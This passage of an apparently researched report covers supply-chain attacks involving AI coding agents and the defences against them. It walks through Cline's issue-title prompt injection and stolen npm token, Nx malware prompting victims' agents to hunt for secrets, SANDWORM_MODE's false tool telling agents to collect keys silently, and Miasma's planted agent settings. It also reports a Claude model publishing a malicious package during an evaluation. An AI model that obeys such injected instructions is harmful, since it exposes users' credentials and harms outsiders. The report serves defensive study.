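| European Commission breach | None reported | CERT-EU found that the Commission received Trivy through normal updates |
| LiteLLM, March | Agents' software could contain the package | LiteLLM connects programs to AI models, but most of its downloads have no published explanation |
| PromptMink | An agent may have chosen the bait, which became part of another agent | Claude Opus is listed as co-author of the change |
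| agent-framework | Agents' software could contain the package | Developers use it to build agents, but the malware mainly sought cloud and pipeline credentials |

These differences affect which measures could prevent the next attack. If an agent chose the package, a more careful model might have chosen a different one. A more careful model would not have helped with agent-framework, where the malware could run before the model received any text. The Commission would presumably have received the same malicious update to Trivy even if it had banned AI agents.

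Software with no AI agent can also use AI packages, so the compromise of an AI package is not necessarily an attack on AI agents. For example, a program that uses LiteLLM only to summarize documents, and cannot run commands or install anything, would have been exposed in the same way as an agent.

Attackers can also steal credentials for agents' tools. In May 2026, attackers compromised durabletask, another of Microsoft's Python packages. Aikido found that the malware searched for the configuration files of several AI coding tools, including Claude and Cursor. These files can contain keys to the services that a user has connected to an agent. Some malware also gives instructions to the agents it finds.

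*Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Claude model that published a malicious package to PyPI during a cybersecurity evaluation. Within an hour, the package had run on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner. This was an accident in a test rather than a criminal attack, but it shows that an agent with access to a registry can harm outsiders as well as its owner.

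### How many of the installs were by agents

None of these reports includes a count of the malicious packages that agents installed, and registries cannot easily produce one. An agent usually runs the same package manager as a person would, so the registry receives much the same request. Many downloads also come from build pipelines and from security companies that scan new packages. Agents could therefore account for anywhere from a handful to many thousands of the 46,996 LiteLLM downloads.

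Public code repositories can show that a model helped add a dependency, as with PromptMink, but only if the developer publishes the code and keeps the co-author label. An agent that installs a package to try something out and then deletes the project leaves no such record.

Publicly reported incidents are not a representative sample. McMahon noticed the LiteLLM malware because it crashed a computer, and security companies tend to write about packages with famous owners or millions of downloads, so quieter attacks on small packages may go unreported. However, an AI model installing malware attracts attention that the same mistake by a person would not.

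To tell whether agents are more vulnerable than people, researchers would need to compare agents' share of malicious installs with their share of all installs. A 30% share of malicious installs would suggest that agents are more vulnerable if they made 10% of all installs, but less vulnerable if they made half. Nobody has published either percentage for these incidents.

There is some reason to expect agents to be overrepresented among the victims. The malicious versions of LiteLLM and agent-framework were probably each available for less than an hour. A developer who installs new packages once a month is unlikely to do so within that hour, while a system that sets up fresh environments all day has a good chance of installing a malicious version. Aikido thinks build pipelines were the most exposed to the agent-framework attack for this reason. Agents that constantly set up new projects would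 run a similar risk, unless they use fixed versions or wait before installing new releases.

The companies that make agents could help answer the question if they log the installation commands their harnesses handle. They could check how often their agents installed LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 on March 24 and compare that with the agents' normal share of downloads.

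## Incidents that combined injected text and malicious packages

Tenet Security's researchers used fake error reports to get coding agents to install a package, but did no harm with it. A few months earlier, an unknown attacker had apparently used a similar combination against Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, and gained the ability to publish Cline's own software. Other attackers have reversed the order, using malicious packages to make victims' own coding agents work against them.

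### An issue title that could reach Cline's releases

On December 21, 2025, Cline set up an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort and answer issues on its GitHub page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start this agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, so a stranger could write a title that made the agent run their code.

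The agent could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change Cline's code. The security researcher Adnan Khan, who found the flaw and described it in *Clinejection* (2026), notes that the only secret the agent could directly access was a key to Anthropic's models. The larger danger was that the agent shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the agent could therefore tamper with files that the nightly job would use. That job held publishing tokens that could also release the main versions of Cline.

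When Khan tested the injection on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the code in every attempt. The same model had resisted attacks best in the Gray Swan competition, but here, as with Tenet Security's reports, the request looked like part of the agent's task. Cline had also placed the title among its own instructions, so there was less to indicate that the text came from outside.

### The missed token

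Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, and tried to reach the company three more times over the next five weeks without getting a real answer. Khan published the flaw on February 9. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline on npm and on OpenVSX, a store for editor extensions. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on February 11 that it had replaced all the credentials. In fact, it had deleted the wrong npm token. Staff had checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

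At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used this token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Apart from the version number, the only change was an install script that installed OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token. Cline had correctly replaced the tokens for its VS Code editor extension, which was unaffected.

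*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) gives the figure of about 4,000 downloads. Likhith works for StepSecurity, whose monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared because a user account had published it, whereas Cline's automated pipeline had published earlier versions. The release still stayed up for most of the working day in Europe.

*Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports that the package has about 418,500 downloads a month, which averages roughly 4,600 every eight hours. The 4,000 downloads therefore look like Cline's normal traffic, some of which may be automated. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day (The Hacker News, 2026), so the script did run on some real machines.

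### How the attacker got the token

Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker could have done with the flaw, but doesn't establish that anyone used it to obtain the token. SafeDep, in *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026), notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), however, states as fact that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. By then the vulnerable agent had been gone for more than a week, so anyone who used it to steal the token must have done so earlier.

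Good circumstantial evidence suggests that someone did. Khan found signs of tampering in Cline's nightly jobs between January 31 and February 3. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes recovering a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened the issue on January 28 with an injection copied from Khan's tests, then opened and closed more issues over the following days. Khan had run those tests in a public copy of the project, where anyone could see them. Khan says the account belongs to someone else.

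If Bargury is right, the attacker learned of the flaw from Khan's tests, almost two weeks before Khan's article appeared. Publishing the article finally got the flaw fixed. If Cline had acted within three weeks of receiving the private report, the attacker would have found nothing to exploit.

The link between the theft and the release is the least certain. Bargury attributes both to the same person with high confidence, and thinks the release was a demonstration by someone who looks for security flaws, because it was harmless and the same account had just tested a project that invites such attempts. But nearly three weeks passed between the issue and the release, and someone else could have obtained the stolen token in that time.

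### Whether an unrequested agent is harmless

Cline says that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and "does not pose a security risk". Plate, who works for the security company Endor Labs, largely agrees, comparing the attack to a prank and telling victims they didn't need to replace their credentials. Likhith considers OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install on someone's machine because it has broad access to files and commands and runs a background service that could give an attacker a lasting foothold.

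Plate and Likhith disagree partly about the facts. According to Plate, the compromised release did not install or start the background service. Likhith's warning describes how OpenClaw works once someone has set it up, so Plate's account fits this incident better. Likhith also cites a serious vulnerability in OpenClaw, but it affected only versions from before the end of January, and the script fetched the newest version.

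Still, Cline's statement is too generous. The release left machines with a program that can run commands, and their owners didn't know about it, so they had no reason to keep it updated. More importantly, the attacker could have run any code on those machines. SafeDep points out that the same script could have delivered a program that steals credentials.

### How the Nx malware used its victims' agents

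Six months before the Cline release, attackers had used an AI agent at the end of an attack rather than the beginning. Nx is a build tool with about 6 million installs a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, where they stayed available for four hours. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) gives the project's own account.

The attackers in this incident also got in through a title, but without a language model. An automated job at Nx processed the titles of proposed code changes in a way that ran commands contained in them, and the attackers used this to steal a publishing token. Cline later recreated the same weakness with a language model between the title and the commands, which makes it harder to fix.

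Once installed, the malware collected credentials with ordinary code and posted them in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. It also looked for three AI tools, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to search the machine for files that might contain secrets. The malware started these tools itself and gave them a task as if it were their user, so this was not an indirect prompt injection.

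Two security companies, Wiz and GitGuardian, analyzed the data that the malware posted. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* and GitGuardian (2025) give somewhat different figures.

| Measure | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets in the first leak | Over 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Victims with an AI tool installed | About 50% | 33% |
| AI searches that worked | Under a quarter sent out data | 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the requested list (26%) |
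| Private repositories later made public | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |

GitGuardian suggests that many of the agents refused to help and calls this an unintended but valuable security control. In Wiz's less favorable breakdown, Claude refused in almost a quarter of its interactions, and Gemini refused less often. Many of the other failures had nothing to do with the agents' judgment. Some tools weren't logged in or had run out of credit, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it could open stopped almost a quarter of its searches. Other agents searched only Nx's own folder and returned about a dozen harmless files.

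The agents found little even when they complied. Wiz counted more than 20,000 files leaked through them, containing fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. The malware's ordinary code did most of the damage. The attackers then used the GitHub tokens it had stolen to make thousands of private repositories public, and GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets there, 11,168 of which still worked.

The malware already ran with the user's access, so the agents gave it no new permissions. Wiz thinks the attackers accepted lower reliability in exchange for flexibility and a method that security software might not recognize. The searches also used the victims' AI credit, although nobody has measured how much.

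### Planted instructions in SANDWORM_MODE

The Nx malware used each agent for a single search. In February 2026, researchers at the security company Socket found malware that tried to use agents for longer. They called it SANDWORM_MODE. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*, it came in at least 19 npm packages and stole keys for nine language model providers. Many of the packages had names similar to those of popular packages, including Claude Code.

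*SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) describes malware that stole credentials from infected machines, used them to spread to other packages and repositories, and added a false tool to the settings of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. Agents read a description of each tool they can use, and users normally don't see these descriptions. The false tool's description contained instructions to collect keys from the machine and not to mention it.

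In this case, a package delivered the prompt injection. The developer had not removed or clicked on anything, but from then on the agent would encounter the attacker's instructions whenever it consulted its tools. Because the settings persisted between sessions, an agent might also collect keys that the developer added weeks after the infection.

There is little evidence that this worked. Raj writes in the introduction that the agent sends the stolen keys out, but the later analysis found that the false tool only saved them to a file on the same machine. Raj found no code that would send that file anywhere and suggests the feature may have been unfinished. A destructive component was also disabled in every sample. SC Media (2026) reports that Socket thinks the attackers were still testing the malware.

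The more conventional parts stole credentials and sent them out without needing an agent's help. Endor Labs, where Raj works, flagged the packages within two to five minutes of publication, and npm has since removed all the known ones. None of these accounts includes the number of victims.

### Miasma and the settings of coding agents

Miasma, a worm that appeared in June 2026, no longer needed its victims to install a package. In May, TeamPCP, the group behind the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, had published the code of the worm from which Miasma descends, so other criminals may have been using that code by June.

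On June 3, the attackers infected 57 npm packages and added files directly to GitHub repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) reports these files in at least 123 repositories. The files contained settings for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code that ran the malware when a developer opened the project. The malware then stole credentials for cloud services, npm and GitHub, and used them to reach more repositories.

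In one case, the worm created a repository for stolen data and began infecting a victim's projects about 25 seconds later. It infected five of them in 49 seconds. SafeDep thinks the worm probably got in through a stolen token but has not confirmed this.

The planted files launched the malware in two ways. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have settings that run a command at the start of a session, so the harness ran the malware without involving the model. VS Code did the same with no AI agent at all. In Cursor, the file was an instruction to the model, and the attack worked only if the model followed it. A model more resistant to prompt injection could therefore have protected Cursor users, but not users of the other tools.

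According to SafeDep's article, a developer only had to open an infected project. SafeDep's later piece, *Config Files That Run Code* (2026), adds that most such tools first ask whether the user trusts the project, but developers click through this question without reading it. The question is a weak obstacle for the attacker because people normally intend to trust a project they have just chosen to work on.

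Uninstalling a package does not remove these files. The published packages for five of the infected projects were clean, so a developer who checked only the package would have found nothing wrong. The files also travel with the source code, so they can reach colleagues who never installed anything.

### The Microsoft repositories

Seventy-three of Microsoft's GitHub repositories went offline on June 5. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (2026) and TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) both report that the Miasma worm had hit all of them. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, which lists the repositories, calls the connection circumstantial.

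Two of the 73 also appear in SafeDep's list, so at least those two were infected. One holds the source code of durabletask, the Microsoft package that attackers had already compromised in May. OpenSourceMalware suspects that whoever held the stolen credentials in May never fully lost them. The other 71 may also have been infected, or may have been taken offline as a precaution.

The first and last repositories went offline 105 seconds apart, two days after the campaign started. The Next Web describes those 105 seconds as the time GitHub took to contain the attack.

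Disabling the repositories also disrupted customers. One repository holds a component that companies use to deploy software to Microsoft's Azure cloud, and their deployments stopped working when it became unavailable. A Microsoft employee attributed this to an "internal management issue" and advised customers to deploy by other means. According to TechRadar, Microsoft notified affected customers and continued to investigate.

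Attackers have kept using the method. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) describes an attack on August 4 in which someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a family of JavaScript packages. The worm used in this attack also planted settings for coding agents in every branch of the source code it could reach.

### What each threat gains from the other

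An injected instruction normally affects one agent for as long as that agent keeps reading it. If Bargury's reconstruction is correct, the instruction injected at Cline led to the theft of a publishing token, which still worked after Cline had deleted the agent that made the theft possible. The attacker needed only a free GitHub account and could try again by opening another issue. Cline concluded that it had in effect been "giving every GitHub user shell access".

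Malicious code usually has the user's permissions already, so it mainly uses agents to persist and avoid detection. A setting planted in an agent can bring the malware back after the victim has deleted the package. An agent that reads a key file for an attacker may also be less likely to set off an alarm than an unfamiliar program.

The table compares the four cases by whether a model had to cooperate, since that determines where a more careful model could have helped.

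| Incident | Did a model have to cooperate? | What the agent's part is known to have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | Yes, to run the first code | Probably the theft of a publishing token |
| Nx | Yes, but only for the extra search | Fewer than 100 working secrets |
| SANDWORM_MODE | Yes, to collect keys through the false tool | Nothing confirmed |
| Miasma | Only in Cursor | Not measured separately |

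So far, agents have mattered most when they gave an outsider a way in. When attackers could already run code on the machine, conventional theft worked better than asking a model for help, at least in the Nx attack, the only one with good measurements. That attack is more than a year old, and today's agents are much better at searching a computer, though they may also refuse more often. Nobody has published comparable measurements for a newer attack.

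The attackers behind Miasma avoided refusals for most of their targets by using the harness rather than the model. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) describes this as a shift from hiding from AI tools to running inside them. This shift makes cleanup harder because a victim has to check the agent's settings and every copy of the project as well as the installed packages. Any credential the victim forgets to replace can restart the attack, as Cline found with a single npm token.

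## Tests of defences against each threat

A more careful model could have stopped the attack on Cline, but not most of the Miasma infections. Some defences aim to keep the model from following a stranger's instructions, some check a package before its code runs, and others limit the damage after an attack succeeds.

### Training and filtering

In Alpay and Alpay's formula, filters lower the chance that an injection reaches the model, and training lowers the chance that the model follows it.

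Training has helped, since attackers on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. It also works regardless of where the text comes from. But the model still has to distinguish instructions that belong to its task from those that don't, and it can fail when an injection looks like help with the task, as Tenet Security's fake error reports did.

A company can add a filter to a model that it did not train, but the results are mixed. AWS's filter could stop Unit 42's test attacks, while the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defense in use, that bypassed 12 published defenses, including filters. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defenses, although most of the original evaluations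 had reported attack success rates near zero. A good score against a fixed list of injections is therefore weak evidence that a filter will stop an attacker who has studied it.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides which actions to take, so it does not depend on the model recognizing an attack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains the design, which builds on Willison's 2023 idea of dividing the work between two models.

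Suppose a user asks an agent to find a plumber's invoice in their email and send the total to their accountant. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. A planning model receives the request and a list of tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and sends it to the accountant.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line.
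3. When a line requires reading the invoice, the interpreter passes the text to a separate, quarantined model. This model's answer becomes a value in the program. It can't change the program, and the planning model never sees the invoice.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and with who may read it. Before a tool call, fixed rules check these tags. One rule might block an email that would send a confidential document to an unauthorized address.

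Hidden instructions in the invoice to delete the user's files would have no effect, because no line of the program deletes files and the quarantined model can't add one, even if it is completely fooled. Foerster and colleagues call attacks of this kind structurally impossible under the design.

Under CaMeL, a malicious invoice could still make the quarantined model report a false total. Foerster and colleagues therefore distinguish control flow, meaning which actions run and in what order, from data flow, meaning the values those actions use. CaMeL guarantees the control flow, but its protection of the data flow depends on how good its handwritten rules are, and most users can't tell which permissions are risky.

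CaMeL also can't handle tasks in which the untrusted text determines what to do, because the planner would have to read that text. Setting up a project from its README is often such a task. A planner could decide in advance to install every package on the project's list, but an attacker who edits the list would still choose the packages. CaMeL would keep the README from adding an unrelated action, such as emailing the developer's keys to a stranger, but it would not by itself stop the attacks that Bagmar and Saraf tested.

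### CaMeL on a computer screen

Planning ahead is fairly easy when an agent has a few well-defined tools. In AgentDojo's simulated accounts, CaMeL's programs averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. Planning is harder for an agent that operates a screen, because the planner has no access to what is on the screen.

Foerster and colleagues had the planner write programs with branches for everything the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice covering the page. At each branching point, a quarantined model described the screen, another check compared the description with what the planner expected, and the interpreter picked the matching branch. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches.

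The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary programs such as browsers and spreadsheets. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed from its own set. Each set appears to consist of the tasks that the agent had completed without protection, since its size matches the agent's unprotected score.

| Model that reads the screen | Tasks in the set | Completed in one attempt | Completed in at least one of five attempts |
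|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

Foerster and colleagues emphasize that the protected Claude agent kept up to 57% of its performance. That figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts worked, but a real user would need some way to pick the right one. With one attempt, the agent kept 28%. This figure is slightly unfair to CaMeL, because even an unprotected agent might not repeat all of its earlier successes. But the unprotected Claude agent was also limited to 15 steps per task, which probably explains why it scored 37.7% rather than its published 58.1%.

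They also report that CaMeL raised the small UI-TARS model's score from 24.4% to 29.0% of all tasks, but the higher score allows three attempts and the lower one appears to allow only one. With CaMeL and a single attempt, the model completed about 22%. Performance depended mostly on the planner, so newer models would probably lose fewer tasks when protected by CaMeL.

The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. Fides, a similar design that plans one step at a time and hides untrusted values from the planner, used 29.6 times as many. A defence against injection can therefore use as much computation as some attacks designed to waste it.

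CaMeL's rules are hard to apply to a screen, because the same click might close a notice or open a malicious site, depending on what is underneath. Foerster and colleagues left the rules out and found that a fake cookie notice could send the agent to an attacker's website by triggering a branch that the planner had written for a genuine notice. They tried comparing the screen with the page's code and using other models as a second check, but attacks got past both defences.

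This is still a smaller problem than an ordinary injection, because the attacker can only misuse actions already in the program. Redirecting a payment, for example, would take several coordinated deceptions. CaMeL seems well worth using for an assistant that handles email and a calendar, even if it completes fewer tasks. For general computer use, the drop in completed tasks measured so far is large enough that many companies would probably rely on a well-trained model instead and limit what it can access.

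### Security prompts and a fixed check

For packages, Bagmar and Saraf compared telling the agent to be careful with having ordinary software check each installation.

In one test, three Codex models received increasingly specific warnings about package names and sources. Without a warning, the models never caught the untrusted registry hidden in a package list. The three warnings raised detection to 33%, 87% and 93%. With or without a warning, the models always installed a package version with a known vulnerability, although one agent remarked that the version was "quite old".

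A warning about versions did work, raising refusals by Sonnet 4.6 from 2 of 10 runs to all 10. That test used a different model and a single package, so the size of the improvement isn't directly comparable. Still, a prompt helped only with the danger it named, so the person writing it has to think of every danger in advance.

The models could often identify a malicious package after installing it. Sonnet installed one in all ten runs, then identified it every time when the user casually asked for a security review. The package's code had already run by then, but a review is still useful because the owner learns to replace any exposed keys.

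The fixed check is a program of about 400 lines that Claude Code runs before an installation command. It looks for:

- names that closely resemble those of popular packages
- packages that don't exist or are very new
- unfamiliar registries, including those hidden in package lists or settings
- versions with vulnerabilities listed in OSV's database

If it finds any of these, it blocks the command. It caught 10 of the 11 scenarios tested. It missed the misleading error message because the recommended package was real and came from the normal registry. Every agent had already rejected that package, and the check caught the vulnerable versions, which no agent had refused.

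Bagmar and Saraf built the check for these same scenarios, so its score shows that the approach can work but doesn't measure how well it would handle new attacks. The check also covers only one kind of installation command, so an agent that installs packages another way would bypass it.

False alarms seem manageable. The name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of PyPI's 1,000 most popular packages. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) cites an estimate by the company Bloom Security that agents install up to about 350 packages a month on a developer's machine. At the same error rate, the developer would see about two false alarms a month. A developer who instead had to approve every installation would face about 12 requests a day and would probably soon stop reading them. However, less popular packages may cause more false alarms, because their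 names are more likely to resemble that of a famous package.

### npm 12

Besides skipping dependencies' install scripts by default, npm 12 closes two less obvious ways for a package to run code during installation.

Dependencies that npm fetches directly from a Git repository could run code during installation even if the user had turned install scripts off, as GitHub explained in February in *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026). npm 12 blocks such dependencies by default. It also stops the automatic builds that npm used to start for some packages even without an install script. Gooding (2026) writes in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* that attackers behind Miasma had already used this route to avoid scanners.

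Gooding, who writes for the security company Socket, says almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation. If so, the new default would have disrupted most of them. But attackers can move the same code into the part of a package that runs when a program loads it, as in the Ultralytics and LiteLLM attacks. An agent that tests a project right after installation would still run that code.

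Approvals are another weak point, because an agent trying to get a project working has an obvious reason to approve any script that npm skipped. By default, npm prints a warning when it skips a script and then finishes the installation, so a package that needed its script may fail only later. A stricter setting turns the skipped script into an error, which at least makes the problem visible immediately. Packages that need approval include the browser-control tools Playwright and Puppeteer. npm's approval tool shows the command a script will run, but not which files it will read or whether it will contact a server.

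### Waiting periods

The waiting period that Node.js recommends for new releases is now the default in some tools. pnpm, an alternative to npm, has required a 24-hour wait since April 2026, according to the blogger Robert. In July, GitHub added a three-day wait to Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates. Security fixes are exempt, so the wait does not leave known vulnerabilities open for longer.

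The table estimates whether three measures would have stopped malicious releases from real attacks.

| Release | Check of name, source and known vulnerabilities | Block on install scripts | One-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | No | No | Probably |
| Cline, February 2026 | No | Yes, unless someone had approved the script | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | No | No | Yes |
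| PromptMink bait | Only if the package was very new | No | Probably not, because the campaign lasted months |

The wait does best because the first four were hijacked releases of genuine packages. Their names and sources were correct and no database yet listed them as dangerous, but someone noticed the malware within hours.

Waiting protects people only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. McMahon found the LiteLLM malware by running it, and if everyone had waited a day, nobody would have found it that way. Automated scanners reduce this problem, since they flagged the malicious agent-framework and Cline releases within half an hour without a victim's report. Attackers may respond by writing malware that stays inactive until the wait is over, which scanners would find harder to detect.

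Dependabot's three-day wait applies only to the updates that Dependabot proposes. An agent that installs packages directly needs the same wait set in its package manager, and it should not have permission to turn it off.

### Trusted publishing and its flaw

Registries also try to stop attackers from releasing hijacked versions. In July 2025, npm introduced trusted publishing to replace stored publishing tokens. A maintainer tells npm which repository and automated workflow may release a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed proof of identity, and npm exchanges it for a credential that expires within minutes. The pipeline therefore holds no long-lived token that an attacker could steal. Each release also automatically carries provenance, a signed record of where and how it was built, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025).

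Bloom Security found that npm had identified the repository by its name rather than by the permanent number GitHub assigns to it. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could take the old name and gain permission to publish the package. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that the exposed packages had more than a million downloads a month between them. That averages several hundred per package, though a much larger project could depend on one of them. The flaw affected only repositories that had not yet published a release of the package through trusted publishing, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

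Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub announced a fix on October 2. A new trusted-publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say in its statement whether it did the same for older arrangements that had already been used for publishing. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

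Even when trusted publishing works as designed, it only confirms where a release came from. On June 1, attackers used a compromised maintainer account to publish more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with the Miasma worm inside. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that npm accepted the releases and that they carried valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another compromised package with valid provenance in September. An agent should therefore not treat provenance as proof that a package is safe.

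npm's staged publishing adds a person to the process. The pipeline uploads a release, and a maintainer has to approve it with a second authentication factor before anyone can install it. Since September, npm has also required a malware scan before approval, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Staged publishing is optional, however, and it relies on the maintainer to notice that something is wrong.

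### Limiting the damage

Some measures work even after an agent has followed an injection or installed malware. The table shows how four of them affect each consequence.

| Consequence | Sandbox | Narrow, short-lived credentials | Restricted outgoing traffic | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted computation | Can limit processor time, but not the model's token use | Limit how long a stolen model key works | Can cut a cryptocurrency miner off from its operator | Stops the bill at a set amount |
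| Arbitrary code execution | Lets the code run but limits what it can reach | Leave the code fewer accounts to misuse | Can block further downloads and remote control | Little effect |
| Exposed credentials | Protects keys stored outside it | Make a stolen key less useful | Can keep a stolen key from leaving the machine | Limits charges on a stolen model key |
| Downstream damage | Can keep the attack from spreading to other machines | Can prevent a release without a person's approval | Can block uploads to other projects | Little effect |

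A sandbox's protection depends on what code runs inside it and what credentials it contains. In the Nx attack, Gemini's folder limits blocked some of the searches the malware ran through that agent, but not the malware's ordinary code, which ran outside those limits. On AgentCore, the credentials inside each agent's virtual machine also gave access to other agents.

Short-lived credentials would probably have helped Cline. npm tokens with publishing rights now last seven days by default and 90 at most, as GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced. If the attacker stole Cline's token by February 3, when Khan last saw signs of tampering, a seven-day token would have expired a week before the malicious release. But a short lifetime does little if the credential can create its own replacement. The person who broke into the European Commission's cloud account used the stolen key to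 create another one.

A token with narrow permissions can also allow more than its name suggests. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes tokens that can prepare a release but not publish it. These tokens can still change which existing version a label points to, so an attacker might be able to direct users to an old, vulnerable release.

How well restrictions on outgoing traffic work depends on where the malware sends its data. The malicious version of Trivy used a web address that resembled Aqua's, and a strict list of approved sites would have blocked it. The Nx malware put stolen secrets in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts, which is harder to block because most development machines need access to GitHub. GitHub is previewing a firewall for its build pipelines, but as of the July announcement, the firewall only recorded outgoing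 traffic without blocking it.

Spending caps can also stop useful work, as in Zheng and Chen's experiment, where capped agents left many tasks unfinished. A cap may still be worthwhile for an unattended agent, since the owner can restart a stopped task but can't easily recover money already spent. The cap has to be set where neither the agent nor anyone using a stolen credential can change it.

In June, GitHub directly addressed the path from injected text to a release by making one kind of cache read-only for less trusted workflows. This kind of cache had connected Cline's agent to Cline's publishing tokens. After the change, an attacker could still have manipulated the agent, but would have needed another way to reach the tokens.

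### Whether package checks are exact

Bagmar and Saraf argue that the harness should check packages, so that the check doesn't depend on a model's intelligence. A program can compare a registry's address with an approved list, or a downloaded file with the one recorded in a lockfile, and get the same answer every time, however persuasive the package's README is. No comparable test exists for whether a sentence on a web page is an attack, because that depends on the context.

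These checks can establish a package's identity exactly, but not whether its code is harmful. The Red Hat packages had the right names, the right registry and valid signatures, so someone had to examine the code to detect the worm. Malware scanners can be wrong, just as filters for injected text can. Even the check for misspelled names is partly a guess, so it sometimes flags a legitimate package.

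CaMeL is the best evidence that defences against prompt injection can also be exact, because its guarantee about which actions can run holds however convincing the injection is. The guarantee doesn't cover the values those actions use, and Foerster and colleagues expect any defence of those values in computer use to remain probabilistic.

Exact checks exist for both threats, but each leaves a question that requires judgment. The checks are easier to adopt for packages. Bagmar and Saraf's check stops an agent from using an unfamiliar registry and doesn't make it worse at its other work, whereas agents using CaMeL currently can't complete many computer-use tasks. A package check also applies when injected text prompted the installation. It might not have stopped Tenet Security's attack, though, because that package came from npm through the normal channels.
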